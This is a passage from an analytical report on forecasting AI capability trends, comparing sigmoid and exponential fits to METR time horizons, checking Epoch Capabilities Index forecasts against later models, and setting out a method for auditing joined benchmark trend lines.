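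That fit minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. The last few models have the longest horizons, so they largely determine the sigmoid. On the original suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes. Missing the Opus horizon by 10% adds about seven times as much squared error as overestimating GPT-4's by a factor of three.

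Those models' horizons also changed the most in minutes when METR replaced its task suite. o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out at intervals of a little under four months. From one model to the next, growth in the horizon accelerated rapidly on the old suite, from 44 minutes to 151, but was nearly constant on the new one, at 93 minutes and then 106.

Ge and colleagues' second model is a chain of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Both curves have ceilings, so the horizon must have one too, regardless of the data. Their proof that growth will level off is correct for this model, but it can't show that real progress has only these two components. A third S-curve, from some new method, would postpone the plateau.

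Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. They say it is unfair to compare its errors with those of METR's trend because the two were fitted differently. They present the work as showing that exponential forecasts are fragile, and call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

METR does not use a logistic trend because it considers the logistic a poor fit for growth that has shown no sign of slowing. It also warns that small changes in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". The second reason is stronger, because a logistic with a distant ceiling fits exponential-looking data about as well as an exponential does. METR's 2025 paper had compared the exponential only with a straight line and a hyperbola, and it fitted much better than either.

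Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they note that the models used to estimate horizons don't include release dates, so the method doesn't force a trend over time. But if tasks between 30 and 300 hours contained another flat stretch like the one they found between 2 and 30 minutes (section 7), horizons would jump across it even if the pace of improvement stayed the same.

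### Horizons published after the forecast

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from six hours to nearly 98, as Aigazine reported. The March correction lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Even with this lower estimate, the horizon had grown by about 400 minutes in ten weeks, compared with 106 minutes over the previous sixteen, whereas one would expect growth to slow after an inflection point.

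*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the sigmoid forecast with the next model's result. It lists the forecast as its first example of people wrongly expecting a trend to flatten.

The result is less decisive than that ranking suggests. Other reasonable analyses put Opus 4.6's horizon as low as 5 hours 20 minutes (section 7), the same as the headline figure for Opus 4.5. But the same adjustments would probably lower Opus 4.5's horizon too. In his January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa says comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the horizons themselves, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

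Claude Mythos Preview's result is also consistent with continued growth. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, the November 2025 time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes would have grown to about 13 hours by 8 May 2026. METR's estimate for Mythos, added that day, was at least 16 hours.

None of this tests the two-component forecast, because it hardly differs from METR's forecast until July. By then the frontier had reached the range where METR's suite no longer gives reliable results. An exponential starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would reach about 50 hours in early November 2026, which METR's current tasks could not reliably distinguish from a plateau at 30 hours.

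The ECI offers indirect evidence against a general plateau in mid-2026. Time horizons and estimated ability have moved together (section 9), so a plateau in horizons should flatten the index too. But the record score rose from 162 in June to 166 in September, before Epoch AI changed its method. Software tasks could still have diverged from the rest of the index.

### Four trends that fit equally well

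*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) compares four possible trends on the revised task suite. Its author fitted ability and task difficulty together, with ability following a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a saturating curve over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in horizons here. The four trends predicted held-out results about equally well, but they give very different dates:

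| Trend in ability | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The data hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about when that would happen. The analysis probably also understates the uncertainty within each trend, because it treats the human times as exact.

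In the comments, a member of METR's team pointed out that data from 2019 onward would probably favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. The author added the older models, and the four trends still fitted about equally well, but the older data showed a bend that no single smooth trend fitted well (section 9 discusses the 2024 break).

Kwa's note makes a similar point about the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding. One of the model's parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing that parameter alone can move the forecast from 2028 to 2050, and Kwa says there is little data to estimate it.

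METR extrapolated its long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months and projected a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. That date now looks late, because Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 3.8 doublings short of 167 hours. Those doublings would take about two years at the long-run rate of one every 196 days, or about 16 months at the faster rate since 2023.

It is also unclear what a horizon that long would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long projects involve other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with a manager's regular feedback. METR can't answer this from its data because none of its tasks require several rounds of interaction with a person.

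### The Rosetta Stone forecast

Ho and colleagues made a simpler forecast by extending a straight line through their estimated abilities. At 0.55 units a year, GPT-5's 2.65 in August 2025 becomes about 4.4 by October 2028. To interpret that number, they fitted the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

and arrived at a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30. The interval is wide because the formula magnifies small differences. An extra 0.1 units of ability multiplies the horizon by 1.45. The units matter too. An ability of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

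When they tested the method on the past, the forecast from September 2024 came out slightly too low (section 9). How large the miss looks depends on the line. If one takes the slope they later estimated for the period before the 2024 break, 0.352 units a year, and starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.81 in June 2024, the forecast for August 2025 is 2.21. GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap of nearly ten months of progress at 0.55 units a year. (This slope uses hindsight about the break, and their own line was probably steeper.)

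Comparing the paper's main forecast with later results requires converting it to ECI points. The conversion rate depends on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the index (section 6). According to Epoch AI's data, it is the June 2024 version, so one unit is about 23.8 points and the forecast slope of 0.55 units a year is about 13.1 points a year. The paper's 95% interval for the slope becomes 10.7 to 16.0 points a year.

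The conversion is approximate, since Epoch AI has added benchmarks and refitted the index. Using GPT-4 instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the lower model gives 22.7 points per unit. The following table starts the forecast from GPT-5's 150:

| Record-holder | Released | Forecast ECI | Range from the slope's interval | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.5 | 153.7 to 155.5 | 155.1 |
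| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.5 | 156.2 to 159.2 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 159.0 to 163.4 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 164.1 | 161.5 to 167.1 | 166 before the refit, 169 after |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 166.5 | 163.5 to 170.1 | 174 |

Through September, scores were slightly above the forecast but well within its range. Fable 5.2 is 7.5 points above the forecast, but part of that gap may come from the refitting of the index. Astra's score is also 3 points higher in the refitted version. The ranges in the table include only uncertainty about the slope, and leave out the scatter of individual models around the trend and the error in each score.

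A straight line has predicted the index fairly well for a little over a year. This is weak evidence that it will still do so in 2028, because a curve that bends gently upward or downward could have fit the same scores.

### Growth must level off, but when?

People who expect a plateau often say that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts this for AI but argues that it can't be used to predict when the plateau will come. It cites repeated United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would soon stabilise in countries where they kept falling, and repeated energy forecasts that annual additions of solar power would level off when they kept growing. These examples show that forecasters can predict a plateau too early, but not how often they do, because they were chosen for being wrong. The essay also describes a real plateau in the airspeed record,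 which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

For a process that nobody understands, the essay suggests Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019 and had lasted seven years, the chance of it lasting at least another t years would be

7/(7 + t)

That gives an even chance of seven more years and a 22% chance of less than two.

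A forecast based on Lindy's law depends heavily on when the trend started. If the current trend began with the break in spring 2024, it was two years old in spring 2026 and had a 50% chance of ending within two more years. If the break was an artifact of the tests, it may be right to count from an earlier start. A forecaster using Lindy's law therefore still has to decide which bends in a joined series are real.

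According to the essay, a forecaster who knows something about the causes of progress can do better. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so a steady climb from compute alone would require exponential growth in compute. They estimate that if compute stopped growing, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). Their forecast of 0.55 would then be nearly double the actual rate. Progress could also exceed the forecast if AI systems speed up AI research.

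*METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives another specific reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and developers can no longer increase that share so quickly. Unlike the general claim about sigmoids, this forecast gives a date and a cause that researchers can check.

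### A straight index and exponential ability

According to Lewis, the ECI's straight line and METR's exponential curve are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. Ho and colleagues' ability scale rises in a straight line at 0.55 units a year, and their formula converts that rise into horizons that grow 7.6-fold a year. Epoch AI converts in the other direction, taking the logarithm of METR's horizons to put them on a roughly linear scale.

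The straight line represents exponential growth in the odds of answering questions correctly, but not necessarily in how capable the models are. With a logistic link, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. On a test with a slope of 1, a gain of 0.55 units raises the odds by 73%. Lewis makes the same point with coding contests, where a model that beats another 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1 but isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at coding.

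Treating hours as the true measure of ability also has odd consequences. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, had one of 12 hours. If ability were proportional to hours, there would have been more progress in those ten weeks than in all the years from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

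## Auditing a published trend line

Anyone with a joined trend line and the scores behind it can check how much of the line's shape comes from the tests. The checks below deal with a bend, the most disputed feature of such lines, but most also work for a plateau or a jump.

### Taking the line apart

The auditor starts by plotting the scores on each test separately, in logits corrected for the floor and ceiling, against the models' release dates. Each test has only one slope, so a change of pace within a test can't come from a mismatch between slopes. If several tests steepen around the same date, at mid-range scores, a real acceleration becomes more likely. If each test rises at its own constant rate and the trend line bends only where it passes from one test to the next, the bend most likely comes from how the tests were joined. For the ECI, Epoch AI publishes each benchmark's fitted curve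 and the observed scores behind it, and its data table includes the release dates.

The next step is to mark which scores lie in the informative range, roughly 5 to 95%. The range of model ability this covers varies a lot between tests. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. With those slopes, WeirdML is informative for models between about 109 and 182, and ARC-AGI for models between about 131 and 159. A model at 174, the record in November 2026, would score about 91% on WeirdML and 99.7% on ARC-AGI, so only its WeirdML score would be a useful measure of its ability. A bend in the trend line that depends on scores outside the informative range deserves little trust until tests that are informative for those models confirm it.

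### Listing the bridge models

For each join, the auditor lists every model with scores on both tests, the two scores, and who ran each test. Estimating the relative slope requires at least two such models, well apart in ability, with informative scores on both tests. Even with seven, the auditor can easily miss a slope difference of 10 or 15% (section 5).

Zhu caught an artifact this way in a price series. The first version of his index, which tracks what AI services cost at a given level of ability, fell by 0.73 a year in logs, or about 52%, up to August 2026. The index dropped in August, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived copies, but the median change among the 203 models with prices in both July and August was zero. The drop therefore reflected the change of source, and Zhu ended the revised series in July, which reduced the yearly fall to 0.51 in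 logs, or 40%.

Having many bridge models isn't enough if the benchmark itself is suspect. To link older and newer models, Zhu used only benchmarks with at least ten scores on each side of July 2024 and a standard deviation of at least 10 points among the later models. Ten of his 64 benchmarks qualified. He could check nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models from different years, and six showed such signs. Developers training on the questions could explain this, but so could other differences between models from different years. Developers had reported 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the rest, so a refit without developers' own scores is also worth trying.

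### Refitting the line

The auditor then refits the line several times, changing one choice at a time:

| Refit | If the bend disappears | If the bend remains |
|---|---|---|
| With another link function | It probably came from the assumed curve | The slopes may still be wrong |
| Without scores outside 5 to 95% | It depended on the curve's tails or a misjudged ceiling | Those explanations become unlikely |
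| With tests of similar slope only | A slope mismatch probably caused it | A shift in subject matter could still explain it |
| With only tests that predate each model scored | Later tests, perhaps suited to the newer models, produced it | A general acceleration becomes more likely |

A bend can also disappear because the refit has less data, so the auditor should compare each refit with others that drop the same amount of data at random (section 9). The last refit makes the slopes less certain because it discards old models' results on newer tests, results that often provide the best link between old and new tests.

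A publisher's robustness checks may cover a different feature of the line from the one being audited. For example, Ho and colleagues tested the average yearly gain (section 6) by dropping random sets of benchmarks, but they didn't test the 2024 bend this way.

### Simulating steady progress

The most useful check is to simulate models that improve at a constant rate and score them on the same benchmarks. The auditor keeps the real release dates and the estimated benchmark difficulties and slopes, and gives the models abilities that rise in a straight line with some random scatter. The simulation should produce scores only where the real table has them. Ho and colleagues scored each simulated model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, but the gaps in real data follow a pattern, with old models missing scores on new benchmarks and new models missing scores on old ones. The auditor then fits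 the simulated scores exactly as the publisher fitted the real ones, and repeats the simulation and fit, say 1,000 times.

If 30% of the simulated runs show a bend as large as the published one, the published bend is weak evidence of acceleration. If fewer than 5% do, random error and gaps in the data are poor explanations for it. But the simulation takes its slopes from the published fit, so it can't detect errors in them. The auditor should repeat the simulation with other plausible slopes, especially steeper ones for the newest tests. A second set of runs with acceleration built in would show whether the method can detect it at all.

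### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a chart like the one in section 9 shows progress of 1 unit a year on test A until year 3, then 1.5 units a year on test B. Test B's true difficulty is 4 and its true slope is 3. The publisher assumes a slope of 2, the same as test A's, and matches the two tests' levels in year 3, which puts test B's difficulty at 4.5 on the chart's scale. The auditor knows the publisher's assumptions but not the true values.

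In the separate plots, scores rise by 2 logits a year on test A and 3 on test B, and neither test bends. So either the models sped up just as the line changed tests, or test B is steeper than the publisher assumed. Three models have results on both tests, and on the middle test from section 5, which has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2:

| Ability | Test A | Middle test | Test B | Middle test, logits | Test B, logits |
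|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 99.3% | 88% | 18% | 2 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% | 3 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 4 | 1.5 |

Scores on Test A can't show how far apart the three models are. If the test has 100 questions, the models together would get about one answer wrong out of 300.

The middle test can reveal test B's slope. From the weakest of the three models to the strongest, scores rise by 2 logits on the middle test and 3 on test B, so test B is 1.5 times as steep. Since the middle test has a slope of 2, test B's slope is 3. Dividing test B's logits by 3 instead of 2 lowers the estimated rate of progress from 1.5 units a year to 1, and the acceleration disappears.

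These are expected scores, though, and real scores contain sampling error. The evidence against the chart is that the gain on test B is 1 logit larger than the gain on the middle test. With 100 questions per test, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 logits (from the formula in section 2). Within one standard error of the estimated slope, the true pace after year 3 could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7 units a year. The audit would have shown that the acceleration is unproven, but not that it is false.

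For an 80% chance of detecting the mismatch at the usual 5% level, each test would need about 620 questions. About 70% of the variance comes from a single score, the strongest model's 98% on the middle test, so a better choice of models or tests saves a lot of work:

| Comparison | Questions needed on each test |
|---|---|
| Middle test, models of ability 3.5 and 4.5 | 620 |
| Middle test, models of ability 3 and 4.5 | 320 |
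| A test with difficulty 4 and slope 2, models of ability 3.5 and 4.5 | 185 |
| Test A, models of ability 3.5 and 4.5 | 9,900 |

Even with 9,900 questions, test A would be unreliable, because a wrong answer key for one question in a thousand would roughly double the strongest model's apparent error rate. All these figures are also calculated as if the comparison test's slope were known. Estimating that slope for the middle test requires earlier models, with abilities between about 1 and 2.5, that have informative scores on both the middle test and test A.

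Switching from logits to probits still leaves an apparent pace of about 1.4 units a year on test B, so a bend that survives a change of link function can still be false. Dropping scores outside 5 to 95% leaves only one record-holder on test B, the year 4 model, so the chart's faster pace depended on scores near the floor and ceiling. Simulating steady progress produces a straight line if test B has a slope of 2, as the publisher assumed, but reproduces the published chart if the slope is 3.

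### Why a similar ranking is not enough

A publisher may defend a line by showing that it looks much the same when the models' ranks replace their abilities. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with its own rank order (section 6). This similarity supports the order of the models but doesn't validate the distances between them.

The false acceleration in the worked audit would pass the same check. The chart puts the frontier at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.5 and 6 in years 0 to 5, which overstates the pace of the last two years by half. Yet those values have a correlation of 0.99 with the ranks 1 to 6, higher than the ECI's correlation with its own ranks.

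Zhu found the same problem in real data when he refitted his ability scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of the 496 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between old and new. But the spacing between models did change, and this lowered the estimated rate at which prices fell for models of equal ability. Using the ability estimates as they stood, the rate went from about 59% a year to 32%. The method he had chosen in advance gave a smaller change, from 40% to 29%, which could be due to chance.

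Agreement between two indices can be just as uninformative. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI, but he points out that almost any competent measure of ability would pass such a check. A better check compares the disputed quantity across versions of the trend line. For an acceleration, that quantity is the pace after the bend divided by the pace before it. In the worked audit, the correction lowers this ratio from 1.5 to 1.

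### Questions for the publisher

Some faults don't show up in the scores at all. In his August 2026 audit of the public record, Costa asked five questions, which in plain terms are:

1. Does the forecast state exactly what it is about, and for which systems?
2. Do enough systems have data on both the predictor and the outcome?
3. Has someone linked the versions of a benchmark statistically, or just placed them end to end?
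4. Does the record include the test set-up and the computing resources each system used?
5. Does the stated uncertainty allow for where the results came from, whether anyone replicated them, and how far they depend on one another?

The second and fifth questions exposed large gaps in his own sample of 62 systems. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so a forecast of time horizons from compute would rest on those seven. Of the 71 quantitative results he counted, 52 came from METR's programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the evidence was about as varied as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources. Because those 52 results come from one set of tasks, they can share errors and are not independent confirmations.

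Costa also lists what a forecaster should report. Adapted to a joined trend line and combined with the checks above, his list suggests that a publisher should disclose:

- what the line is meant to measure, and for which models;
- every score, including those left out of the fit, with its date, source, test version, harness and computing budget;
- each test's floor, ceiling, difficulty and slope, with uncertainties, and the rules for adding and retiring tests;
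- the bridge models at each join and their scores on both sides;
- the link function and any penalty or prior, with the line redrawn under at least one alternative;
- how often simulated steady progress produces the same feature;
- earlier versions of the line, and a forecast fixed in advance that others can score after the tests change.

Epoch AI's documentation for the ECI already covers much of this, including the formula, the priors and the rule for including models. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that developers may report only their best results, and says that its own test runs and independent leaderboards reduce the problem. Since each refit can change old scores (section 6), anyone auditing the line needs a dated copy of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no error bars because Epoch AI uses them to fix the scale, and every other model's error bars describe its position relative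 to those two.
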